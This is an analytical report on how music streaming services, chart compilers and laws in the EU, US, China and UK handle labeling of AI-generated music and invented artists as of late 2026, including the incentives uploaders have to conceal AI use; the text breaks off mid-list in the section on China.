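In August 2025, a month after the makers of The Velvet Sundown admitted using AI, Spotify did not label AI-generated music, although YouTube, Meta and TikTok already labeled AI-generated content, according to Michigan Public. By December 2026, most of the big music services had introduced or planned an AI label or a ban. Their rules differ, so the same song can carry an AI label on Deezer and none on Spotify.

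### What the labels describe and who supplies the information

An AI label can apply to a recording or a performer, and it can be based on information from the uploader or on the service's own checks.

| Measure | Start | Describes | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's disclosure rule | March 2024 | The upload | Uploader, or YouTube for its own AI tools | A visible AI label |
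| Deezer's tag | June 2025 | The recording | Deezer's detection software | An AI label, no recommendations |
| Bandcamp's ban | January 2026 | The recording | Users' reports and staff review | Removal |
| Spotify's AI Credits | April 2026 (beta) | Parts of the track | Uploader, through the distributor | A line in the song's credits |
| Verified by Spotify | April 2026 | The performer | Spotify's review | A checkmark for human artists |
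| Tidal's label, then ban | Summer 2026, with the ban from December 9 | The recording | Tidal's software | No royalties, then deletion |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | September 2026 | The performer | Uploader or Spotify's review | A badge, no recommendations by default |
| Apple Music's "Made With AI" | Planned for late 2026 | The recording | Record labels and distributors | A visible AI label |

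When uploaders declare their own use of AI, they can describe it in detail, and no one is falsely accused. Declarations fail when an uploader has a reason to hide that use. A service can catch such uploaders by running its own detector, but the detector makes mistakes, most often on altered and AI-assisted tracks.

### Services that check the recording themselves

Deezer tags AI-generated music without asking the uploader. *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform*, an article on the Irish music site Nialler9, praises this approach but overstates Deezer's policy by saying the service "demonetises AI music completely". Deezer withholds royalties only for fake plays.

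When Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated songs in the summer of 2026, it also began scanning its catalog and labeling the songs its software identified. In late November it announced that it would ban such songs from December 9. Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*, reports that the company expects to turn away up to 85,000 new AI-generated songs a day. Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, puts the number of deletions at about 27 million and writes that Tidal will also block distributors from uploading such audio.

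According to Tidal, nobody has ever played 96 percent of its AI-generated songs. If it does delete 29 million, only about 1.2 million of those will ever have been played, so few subscribers should notice. Tidal also said that over 43 percent of the tracks it received in the previous 90 days were fully AI-generated. That is close to Deezer's 44 percent in April and somewhat below Deezer's later peaks, which makes Deezer's counts more believable. However, the two companies' figures are independent only if Tidal doesn't use Deezer's software, which Deezer has licensed to other companies since January.

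Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has a stricter rule than Tidal, which bans only wholly AI-generated music. Since January 2026, Bandcamp has banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI". Someone who writes lyrics and uses Suno to generate the vocals and music would seem to break Bandcamp's rule, but Tidal might allow the song. Bandcamp relies on users to report suspected AI-generated music and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion. Qobuz, a French streaming service, contractually forbids its suppliers to deliver fully AI-generated music and removes any it finds.

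When a streaming service bans AI-generated music, the tracks that get past the ban carry no label, and listeners may reasonably assume that all the music on the service is human-made.

### Services that ask the uploader

In September 2025 Spotify promised credits that would show which parts of a song involved AI, instead of a yes-or-no label. It described the use of AI as "a spectrum, not a binary." The credits use a format from DDEX, an industry body that sets standards for the data that record labels and distributors send with their music. Nineteen companies, including DistroKid and CD Baby, were working on the standard with Spotify at the time. Universal and Warner supported it without joining that group, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*.

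A musician tells the distributor which parts of a song involved AI, the distributor passes this on with the recording, and Spotify shows it in the song's credits on its mobile app. The first version of this feature went live on April 16, 2026, and covers contributions such as vocals, lyrics and production. Spotify promises not to recommend a track less because of such a credit. It also warns that a missing credit doesn't mean the musician used no AI, since the system depends on musicians disclosing it and some distributors don't offer the option yet.

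AI Credits suit AI-assisted tracks well. A band that adds a generated string part to its own playing can disclose that part, which a detector would probably miss. But an AI act that wants to pass as human can leave the form blank.

Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of voluntary AI credits a day, but it is unclear how many tracks they cover. If Spotify counts each role separately and a typical track credits AI in three, 30,000 credits would cover only 10,000 tracks, while Deezer detects nearly 90,000 AI-generated uploads a day. The credits also include songs that are mostly human work, so the share of fully AI-generated tracks whose uploaders disclose it could be even lower.

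Apple Music asks record labels and distributors to tag music when AI created "a material portion" of it, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. Apple plans to show these tags to listeners as "Made With AI" labels before the end of 2026. Suppliers must decide for themselves whether a generated chorus in a human song is "material", so they could easily tag similar songs differently. Apple reportedly found that about a third of its monthly uploads are fully AI-generated, so it presumably can detect them and could check suppliers' tags against its own findings.

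YouTube and TikTok require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated or meaningfully altered content, and the platforms themselves label content made with their own AI tools, according to the MIT Media Lab paper *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026). 404 Media reports that the AI act Slime Dot carried an AI label on YouTube but not on Spotify.

Some listeners have built their own databases to fill gaps in the services' labelling. SoullessMusic.com, which Graeme Fulton set up after he could no longer tell which music was AI-made, lists Slime Dot as "almost certainly AI", based on an analysis of three tracks and how quickly the act released music. SlopTracker, a site where people can check Spotify links, estimated a 95 percent chance that Suno had made one of the act's songs. These sites are useful, but they could mistakenly list a prolific human producer.

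Disclosure rules don't guarantee an AI label, even when a file contains evidence that AI made it. LeeYouk describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded material carrying standard signals that it was AI-generated. The platforms labeled only 61 percent of these uploads and often removed the signals. Of the deepfakes that experts identified in the study's sample, only 33 percent carried an AI label from the platform. The audit covered social media posts, not music catalogs, but distributors and streaming services would have to pass such signals along in much the same way.

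### Verified by Spotify

Spotify's first measure about performers was Verified by Spotify, a checkmark for human artists it has reviewed, which it launched on April 30, 2026. According to the newsletter AI Musicpreneur, Spotify looks for sustained listener interest, compliance with its rules, and signs of a real artist on and off the service. Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated or AI-persona artists are not eligible.

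Spotify bases its checkmark on a review of the artist's profile, not of each recording. CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* wrongly describes the checkmark as showing whether a person or AI created a song. A verified singer could later release an AI-generated track and keep the checkmark unless Spotify noticed and removed it.

By August, Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, most of them belonging to independent artists. Spotify says the verified profiles represent more than 99 percent of the artists its listeners actively search for. That covers famous and moderately known acts well, but people rarely search for the pianist on a sleep playlist, so the figure is a poor measure of coverage where ghost artists are most common. An unverified profile might belong to an AI act, a production company or a little-known human musician.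 AI Musicpreneur reports that Spotify's instructions mention 10,000 monthly listeners and 1,000 followers as a way of deciding whom to review first.

The same newsletter accuses the reviewers of inconsistency because they verified angelbaby, a virtual act fronted by a cartoon character, but not ai.mogen, an AI clone of the singer Imogen Heap's voice made with her consent. The decisions may be less contradictory than they look, since consent is not one of the published criteria and a profile devoted to a cloned voice is a fairly clear case of an AI-generated artist. Still, listeners who see the checkmark on a cartoon character can't tell what Spotify has confirmed.

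### How the AI Persona badge works

The Next Web sums up the AI Persona badge as a reversal, since Spotify had been marking the humans and would now "mark the machines". The company announced it on August 11, 2026. The process has five steps:

1. **Declaration.** Anyone who runs a profile can turn on an "AI Persona" setting in Spotify for Artists. They can't turn it off again in the normal way, although the help page has instructions for someone who set it by accident.
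2. **Review.** Spotify looks for other profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a photorealistic person made with AI. It uses detection tools and human reviewers, and starts with profiles above an audience size that it has not published.
3. **Badge.** A profile that declared itself gets the badge "AI Persona", and one that Spotify identified gets "Likely AI Persona". Listeners can tap the badge to see which applies.
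4. **Notice and appeal.** Spotify notifies the artist, who can confirm the finding, which changes the badge to "AI Persona", or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Only Spotify can remove a badge that it applied, and it may review the profile again if the name, picture or biography changes.
5. **Recommendations.** Spotify leaves the act's music out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, except for listeners who have shown deliberate interest, for example by following the act.

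The fourth step could hurt human musicians. A musician who seldom opens the dashboard could miss the notice and stop being recommended without knowing why. A reviewer could also mistake a singer who uses a synthetic portrait out of shyness for an AI Persona.

The fifth step, excluding badged acts from Spotify's own recommendations, matters most for an AI act's audience. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that a badged act's music can reach a listener's feed only if the person follows the act or searches for it. Listeners can also find the music on playlists made by other users, which the exclusion doesn't cover. An act like The Velvet Sundown could therefore still find its first listeners on such playlists, but Discover Weekly would not then recommend its songs to more people.

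Spotify promised in August that its AI persona badges would appear next to songs in playlists from mid-September, so listeners would not have to open an artist's profile to see them. In October, Spotify's help page for listeners still listed this as "coming soon". By November 13, when Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026) appeared, Spotify's page for artists listed playlists and the screen for the song now playing as places where the badge appears, with a note that the rollout was gradual and some people might not see the badges yet.

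### What has happened since September

Spotify said in its October 20 statement that it had put the badge on thousands of profiles, Stereogum reported. It did not say how many of those profiles were self-declared, which would be the best available evidence of whether uploaders are honest when disclosure loses them listeners. If nearly all the badges read "Likely AI Persona", self-declaration is not working.

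Spotify hasn't published an error rate, the number of appeals, or how many succeeded. No well-known case of a human artist wrongly given a badge has emerged, which is mildly reassuring. But the system is less than three months old, Spotify reviews bigger acts first, and an obscure musician's complaint probably wouldn't make the news.

Spotify also promised a tool for listeners to report suspected AI Personas. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, writes as if listeners could already use it, but Spotify said only that it would arrive "in the coming months". Reports from listeners would help with smaller profiles, which the reviewers may not reach for a long time. They could also lead to pile-ons against real singers if amateur detectives, like those who scrutinized Sienna Rose, wrongly accuse them.

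### What the badge leaves out

The badge depends on the artist's portrait, so only some ghost artists receive it. The table covers the case in which Deezer's software recognizes the generator and the uploader declares nothing.

| Profile | Deezer's tag | Spotify's AI Credits | AI Persona badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic invented singer, AI-generated tracks | Yes | No | Yes, if Spotify reviews it |
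| Cartoon singer, AI-generated tracks | Yes | No | No |
| Real singer, AI-generated track | Yes | No | No |
| Invented pianist with an AI-generated portrait, human-made tracks | No | No | Yes, if Spotify reviews it |
| Invented pianist with no portrait, human-made tracks | No | No | No |

The badge doesn't cover some tracks by real singers, such as "Rubberz," which the rapper Fenix Flexin released on June 5, 2026. Listeners soon accused him of using AI because the song was synth-pop with a British-accented vocal, unlike anything else in a decade of West Coast rap. He and his producer denied it for two months. Another producer, Medasin, then published an analysis that pointed to a generator called Treblo, and The Verge reported brittle hi-hats and chorus vocals that sounded like a low-quality MP3. Treblo's co-founder said the song had been made on its platform. On August 7, according to Nialler9,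 Fenix Flexin wrote, "never said I didn't use AI," and insisted that AI had nothing to do with the recording process.

The share of "Rubberz" that came from a generator is still in dispute, though the co-founder's statement is strong evidence that it was large. The dispute doesn't affect the badge, because Fenix Flexin is a real person with real photographs. Nialler9 points out that he would more plausibly qualify for Verified by Spotify. AI Credits would have covered the song only if he had voluntarily disclosed the AI use he was publicly denying.

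The case also shows that appeals might be hard to judge if Spotify ever labeled tracks. Fenix Flexin posted a video of the song split into separate parts in a recording program, apparently to prove that he had built it by hand. Medasin and others replied that anyone can split a finished AI-generated song into parts with ordinary software. Fenix Flexin later deleted the video.

The easiest way around the badge is to use a cartoon image. The help page that Hypebot quotes exempts stage names and characters that are not photorealistic. That makes sense for openly fictional acts such as Gorillaz, but an uploader whose act gets the badge could replace the portrait with a drawing, ask for another review, and keep releasing the same AI-generated songs. Spotify might still recognize some of the songs as low-effort music and stop recommending them.

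The AI Persona badge doesn't apply to most Perfect Fit Content. Spotify defines an AI Persona by its visual identity, so an invented biography like Ekfat's doesn't qualify, and much of this music has abstract cover art and no portrait. AI Credits don't apply either if, as the reporting indicates, people made the recordings.

One possible exception is a profile with an AI-generated picture of a realistic person. If any of the pictures that Liz Pelly suspected of being AI-generated fits this description, the badge should apply even though session musicians recorded the music, because Spotify says a badged artist's music may be fully human-made. Spotify would then have to remove the tracks from its own editorial playlists, though the supplier could avoid this by using a picture that doesn't show a person. Verified by Spotify might expose more of these profiles, since invented artists have no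 presence outside the service, but the only sign would be a missing checkmark, which many unknown human musicians also lack.

Labels on some acts may also make unlabeled acts seem more credible. LeeYouk summarizes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Something similar could happen on Spotify if listeners take a missing badge to mean that someone has checked the profile, though probably nobody has checked the small ones.

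### Why uploaders have a reason to stay silent

Suppose an AI act earns $1,000 a month, $700 from Spotify's recommendations and $300 from followers, searches and users' playlists. The act earns $300 if the uploader declares it an AI Persona, or if the uploader says nothing and Spotify finds out. If Spotify never finds out, it earns $1,000. The uploader therefore never earns less by staying silent than by declaring the act.

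More generally, let *N* be the income that doesn't depend on recommendations, *G* the income that does, and *q* the chance that Spotify identifies the act. Then

income if declared = *N*

expected income if silent = *N* + (1 − *q*) × *G*

The uploader gains (1 − *q*) × *G* by keeping quiet. Spotify could make that a bad bet by adding a penalty for acts it catches, which would have to be greater than *G* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. Or it could reward declared acts with a benefit worth more than (1 − *q*) × *G*, such as a limited place in recommendations. In the example:

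| Chance that Spotify identifies the act | Expected monthly income if silent | Penalty needed | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $930 | over $6,300 | over $630 |
| 50% | $650 | over $700 | over $350 |
| 90% | $370 | over $78 | over $70 |

Spotify could rely on a small penalty if it caught nearly everyone who failed to disclose AI-made music. If it caught only 10 percent, it would need a very large one, and a fine of six months' income would be very harsh for a human musician whom reviewers had misjudged. Better detection therefore matters more than harsher punishment, and it makes a fair penalty possible.

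The Next Web noted in August that Spotify had described no penalty beyond the badge and the loss of recommendations. If an undeclared act does well for six months before a reviewer reaches it, the uploader has earned an extra $4,200, and nothing in the announced policy would take it back. Declaring would therefore be the worse choice even for an uploader who was certain to be caught eventually.

The example includes only money from streams, though some uploaders have other goals. Hypebot's guide advises people who run AI personas to declare them, because this looks better to listeners than being caught. An act that wants loyal fans, a record deal or press coverage may lose more from a scandal than from an AI badge. A supplier of background music with 300 profiles would lose much less from a scandal, since few listeners know any of the names.

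Spotify doesn't penalize tracks for carrying AI Credits, so uploaders lose nothing in recommendations by declaring AI use. But it also doesn't appear to check the credits against the recordings, and when the chance of being caught is close to zero, no reasonable penalty can deter people from hiding AI use. The credits Spotify still receives every day must come from people with other motives, such as pride in their methods, or from people who wouldn't volunteer the information but also wouldn't lie if a distributor asked directly.

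### Disclosure also costs trust

Uploaders who disclose their use of AI may lose trust even if the service does not penalize them. LeeYouk reports that Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people judged someone who had used AI for a task. Those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required.

The experiments covered several kinds of work, so the result may not fully apply to songs. Trusting a person is different from enjoying a song, and Stammer and colleagues measured a small and uncertain drop in liking. Musicians whose fans care about the person behind the songs have the most reason to worry.

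Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. An uploader therefore does best by staying silent without being caught, worse by disclosing, and worst by being exposed. The loss of trust after exposure works like the added penalty in the payoff example, but only for acts that listeners already trusted.

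Musicians who used AI for one small part of a song may be reluctant to disclose it because listeners might assume that AI made the whole song. Altay and Gilardi, whose study LeeYouk also summarizes, linked people's skepticism toward headlines labeled as AI to an assumption that AI had done all the work. A content creator LeeYouk interviewed never mentioned using AI to extend magazine images, fearing that viewers would think the whole post was generated and scroll past. Spotify's credits name the part that involved AI, so they seem less likely than Apple's "Made With AI" to cause this misunderstanding, if listeners open them.

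### Which AI songs count on the charts

Chart compilers face a harder choice than streaming services, because a song is either on the chart or off it. In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the record industry's trade body, excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") from Sweden's official chart. The song, credited to a singer called Jacub, had collected about five million Spotify streams within weeks and topped Spotify's own Swedish chart. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten traced it to people connected with a Danish music company, who said that experienced songwriters had used AI as a tool under human control.

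IFPI Sweden barred mainly AI-generated songs from its chart. Jacub's makers could argue that their song wasn't mainly AI-generated, since human writers had worked on it, but the compilers treated the generated performance as decisive. Listeners in Sweden could therefore find the same song at number one on one list and missing from another. The rule applies to the recording, so it would also exclude a mainly AI-generated track by a real singer but allow a human-made track by a ghost artist.

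*Billboard* was more permissive. It used Deezer's software to identify AI-generated songs on its charts and reported on the acts it found, but Xania Monet and Breaking Rust kept their places. Its charts therefore remain a record of what people bought and played, even where a song needed very few purchases to reach the top.

IFPI published guiding principles on the chart eligibility of AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks in the summer of 2026, days after the dispute over "Rubberz" peaked. Nialler9 writes that "Rubberz" is already on record as the first fully AI-generated song on a major American chart. Breaking Rust had earlier chart success, so that claim depends on which charts count as major. It also depends on the song being fully AI-generated, which Fenix Flexin disputes.

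### How book and game stores handle disclosure

Amazon and Valve, which runs the game store Steam, also rely mainly on what creators tell them. Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to declare AI-assisted work, and Amazon doesn't show the declarations to readers. Amazon also limited how many new titles an account could publish per day, which slows down mass uploaders without having to detect AI. Since January 2024, Valve has asked game developers to describe the AI-generated content in their games, and it prints much of the description on the store page. Steam's approach is the closest to AI Credits, but buyers usually visit a game's store page, while someone listening to a playlist has little reason to open a song's credits.

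## What the law requires

Suppose someone makes ten songs with a woman's voice in Suno, generates photographs of a singer with AI, and uploads everything to Spotify through a distributor. The profile has an invented name and a short biography, and does not mention AI. The singer resembles nobody in particular, so no real performer can complain. Whether anyone involved has broken the law depends on the country.

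| | Generator company | Uploader | Streaming service |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must mark its output so that software can recognize it | Must probably tell listeners, if the music earns regular income | No duty under the AI Act |
| United States, federal law | No labeling duty | Must not deceive consumers | Must not deceive consumers |
| California | Must add a hidden mark and offer a visible or audible one | No labeling duty | Probably no labeling duty |
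| China | Must add hidden marks and, in many cases, visible or audible ones | Must declare the use of AI | Must check files and label them |
| United Kingdom | No labeling duty | Must not mislead consumers | Must not mislead consumers |

### The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers disclosure and has applied since August 2, 2026. It gives separate duties to "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them for more than personal purposes. In the example, Suno and the maker of the image generator are providers, and the uploader may be a deployer.

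The European Commission's *Article 50* requires AI providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The duty applies to American companies such as Suno if people use their output in the EU.

Generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty has therefore only just begun to apply to the systems that made most of today's AI music, and it is too early to tell how well the companies are complying.

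The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that sign it agree to use digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and to provide a tool that detects the marks. Keeping fingerprints of everything they generate is optional. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Suno, Udio, Spotify or Deezer. Companies that haven't signed must show that they comply in another way, and can expect more questions from regulators. In July, Suno said it was investing in watermarking and audio fingerprinting, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says 'transparency is important'*.

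Listeners cannot see or hear these marks. They learn of them only if the uploader, the distributor or the streaming service passes the information on.

### Whether an invented singer is a deepfake

The AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them. It defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that people would mistake for genuine. Read literally, this definition does not cover a singer who never existed.

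The European Commission rejects the literal reading in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It considers it enough that the simulated person "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The guidelines explicitly count realistic AI-generated personas as persons, along with characteristics such as a voice or a performance. The Commission reasons that the rule is meant to reduce deception and fraud, and that a convincing fake person can deceive people as well as a copy of a real one can. PPC Land wrote that the guidelines address AI-generated artist portraits only in general terms, but the mention of personas is fairly specific.

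The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. An uploader who challenged a fine would have a decent argument, because the Commission comes close to replacing "existing" with "realistic", and courts tend to read rules that carry penalties narrowly. But until a court rules, national authorities will probably follow the Commission.

The content must also falsely appear authentic to the audience the deployer can foresee. The uploader's intentions do not matter. Most streaming users think their playlists contain no AI-generated music, so a realistic portrait on an ordinary artist profile probably meets this test, while a cartoon singer's portrait does not. Oddly, the duty could shrink as AI music spreads, because people who expect unfamiliar singers to be artificial are not misled.

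The songs are a harder case than the portraits. The Commission's examples of artistic deepfakes include AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists. The songs in the example copy nobody's style, but they contain a realistic human voice, which the Commission counts among a person's characteristics. It is unclear whether a generated piano piece, which has neither a face nor a voice, would be a deepfake. The rule is therefore least certain for background music, where ghost artists are common.

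### Where the label would go

Article 50 has a lighter rule for deepfakes in "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work. The guidelines name music as an artistic work, so a song on Spotify should qualify.

The code of practice calls for a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning of an ordinary audio deepfake, such as a cloned newsreader, plus an icon if there is a screen. For a song, an icon beside the track is enough, as long as people can see it without clicking on anything. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, criticized the lack of detailed guidance on what this lighter disclosure should look like. The final guidelines, published a month later, still left that to case-by-case judgment.

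The singer's portrait may not qualify for the lighter rule. The Commission excludes content from that rule if its nature could be unclear to the audience, and a photograph on an artist's profile appears to show who is singing. Marking the picture itself would be the cautious choice.

Spotify's existing tools only partly solve the uploader's problem. The Commission does not consider information clear if it is hidden under layers of menus. Listeners have to open a song's credits to see Spotify's AI Credits, so these alone would probably not be enough. The AI Persona badge is easier to see, but it describes the singer, not the recording, and an act that carries it loses its recommendations. An uploader could instead write "AI" on the cover art, which appears next to the song on every service.

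The AI Act does not require a label on the biography, even if it is false. Its rule on text covers only publications that inform the public about matters of public interest, and a human-written biography falls outside the Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might cover a false biography, because it prohibits traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions, whether or not they use AI. The directive is also more relevant to Ekfat, the invented Icelandic beat maker, since the AI Act does not apply to recordings by people.

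### Who is outside the European rule

Someone who uses AI purely for personal purposes is not a deployer, but according to the European Commission, people who regularly gain an economic benefit are acting professionally. A hobbyist whose songs never reach Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum earns nothing there and is probably exempt, while an act that earns monthly royalties is not. Living outside the EU does not exempt an uploader who authorizes distribution there, as anyone who releases a song worldwide does.

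Older songs are exempt too. Deepfakes generated before August 2, 2026 need no label, and for images and audio the date of creation matters, not the date of release. This exempts The Velvet Sundown's three albums, Sienna Rose's 45 songs, and nearly all of the 42 million AI-generated tracks that Deezer detected up to August. An uploader could also claim that a new song was made before the cutoff, which would be hard to disprove without a date in the file. The title of Hypebot's *The Era of Unlabeled AI Content in Europe Is Ending* (2026) is therefore too optimistic, at least for the existing music catalog.

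Streaming services and distributors are not deployers if they only pass on what others have made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but they are not liable under the AI Act if they don't. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and suggests labeling deepfakes as one way to do so. The Commission has designated YouTube as such a platform but had not designated Spotify by the end of 2025.

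### What breaking the European rule costs

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is the lower of the two. A self-employed uploader would probably count as one, so the fine would be a very weak deterrent.

The AI act in the earlier example earns $1,000 a month, $700 of it from Spotify's recommendations. Its annual turnover is $12,000, so the maximum fine would be $360. Declaring the act an AI Persona would cost the uploader about $8,400 a year, so even an uploader certain to be fined every year would earn more by not declaring it. An authority might raise the total by treating each song as a separate offense, but it would still have to find the uploader. Nobody has yet identified the makers of The Velvet Sundown.

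The fines are a more serious threat to generator companies. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation can file a complaint. No authority is known to have taken action against an unlabeled AI-generated act, which isn't surprising after four months. The Commission's reading of "existing persons" is therefore still untested.

### Deception under United States law

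No federal law in the United States requires AI labels on music. The closest general rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Gerber argues that the act could apply when services promote AI-generated artists without disclosure and listeners believe they are supporting real performers. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission does not have to prove intent.

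In the example, the invented biography would be better evidence of deception than the silence about AI. The FTC would also have to show that the information matters to listeners. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 43 percent of streaming users said they would skip AI-generated music, which suggests that it does. But subscribers lose no money to the uploader. Someone who bought the song as a download would have a clearer complaint.

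A case against Spotify over the same biography would be harder, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what others publish on them. It does not protect Spotify's own statements, so the company's old "Verified Artist" mark, which was easy to misread, would have been a better target. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over an AI-generated act.

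States have consumer-protection laws, and Texas has begun to use its own against streaming services. On April 22, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that he had sent formal demands for information to Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Benesch (2026), a law firm, noted that authorities may not need to prove intent or that consumers relied on the missing information. The investigation concerns undisclosed payments for promotion, not AI, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas AG accuses music platforms of accepting bribes to promote artists* reports that it covers financial arrangements with record labels or third parties to boost playlist placement. Perfect Fit Content might count as such an arrangement if Spotify's suppliers accepted lower rates in return for placement. No lawsuit from the investigation is known.

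### California, New York and laws on copied voices

California's AI Transparency Act is the closest American equivalent to the European marking rule. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible or audible one, and provide a free detection tool. Violations cost $5,000 a day. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2, 2026.

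The uploader in the example could decline the audible label. From January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show users the origin data in files, but it defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines. A music streaming service does not clearly fit any of these categories.

Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated figures that look like human performers but not like any identifiable person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law applies only to advertising and exempts audio ads. A video ad for the invented singer's album might need a notice, but her Spotify profile probably would not, unless a court treated the profile as advertising.

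Laws on voice copies give rights to the person being copied, so they do not help when the singer never existed. A real singer could object only if the generated voice were recognizably theirs. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices against unauthorized imitation. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar national right and let people demand the removal of realistic copies, but it had not become law by the end of that year. Jason Isbell and other musicians have sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts, accusing it of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

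### Copyright and royalties

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Copyright does protect the parts a person creates, such as lyrics, and a person's creative arrangement or modification of AI output. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-authorship requirement in March 2025 in a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

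Telisha Jones can therefore own the lyrics she writes for Xania Monet, but she probably cannot own a recording that Suno generated from them. An uploader who only typed a few requests may own nothing. Since 2023 the Copyright Office has also required people who register a work to disclose AI-generated content that is more than trivial, but people can publish and earn money from a song without registering it.

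An AI act can earn money on Spotify even if its music has no copyright, because the service pays for recordings under its contracts with labels and distributors. Songwriting royalties, about a fifth of the total, are more vulnerable because they depend on a copyrighted composition to license. So it mattered that Michael Smith's representatives told the Mechanical Licensing Collective that his bot-played songs were "human-authored". In October 2025 the collecting societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN announced that they would register partly AI-generated compositions but not wholly AI-generated ones.

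The uploader also has little protection against copying. If another person downloaded the ten songs, uploaded them under a different invented name and collected the royalties, the original uploader would have no American copyright to enforce and would have to rely on the rules of distributors and streaming services.

### The Discovery Mode suit

*Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025) came closest to testing whether a streaming service must disclose paid promotion, but the case ended without an answer. Capolongo, a New York subscriber, complained that Spotify's Discovery Mode was a modern form of payola, the old practice of secretly paying radio stations to play songs. Federal payola law covers broadcasters and not streaming services, so she argued instead that Spotify deceived its users. She alleged that she had wanted music outside the mainstream but got Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber.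 She asked the court to make Spotify disclose when commercial considerations influence its recommendations.

On April 30, 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sent Capolongo's dispute with Spotify to private arbitration. He found that she had accepted Spotify's terms when she opened her account in 2021, and again when she kept using the service after being notified of changes, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. He dismissed her class claims permanently and paused the case until the arbitration ends. As The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* points out, Spotify did not win a ruling that Discovery Mode is lawful.

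The loss of the class claims matters most. Capolongo sought about $5 to $21 for herself and more than $5 million for the class. At those amounts, it would take roughly 240,000 to a million subscribers to reach $5 million. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration alone over $21. Spotify's terms would equally hinder a listener who felt deceived by an AI act or by Perfect Fit Content. Attorneys general are not bound by those terms, which makes the Texas investigation more important.

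Musicians have also had little success holding Spotify responsible for what others do on it. Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good* reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed the rapper RBX's proposed class action over bot streams, finding that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from misconduct by third parties. The same reasoning could also defeat a musician's claim for income lost to undisclosed AI acts.

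In September 2026, Universal Music Group sued the distributor DistroKid, accusing it of deceptive trade practices and of flooding streaming platforms with undisclosed AI-generated music, according to *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026). These are allegations from a company that competes with this music for royalties, and no ruling is known. If Universal won on the disclosure claim, distributors would have a strong financial reason to check what uploaders tell them, which neither European nor American law clearly requires them to do now.

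### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, go further than Europe's because they also bind the services that distribute AI-generated content. Generators must put hidden information in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, add a label that people can see or hear. For audio, this can be a spoken notice, a recognizable sound or a sign on the screen. Users who publish the content must declare it. A platform must then check each file and choose among three notices:

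- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
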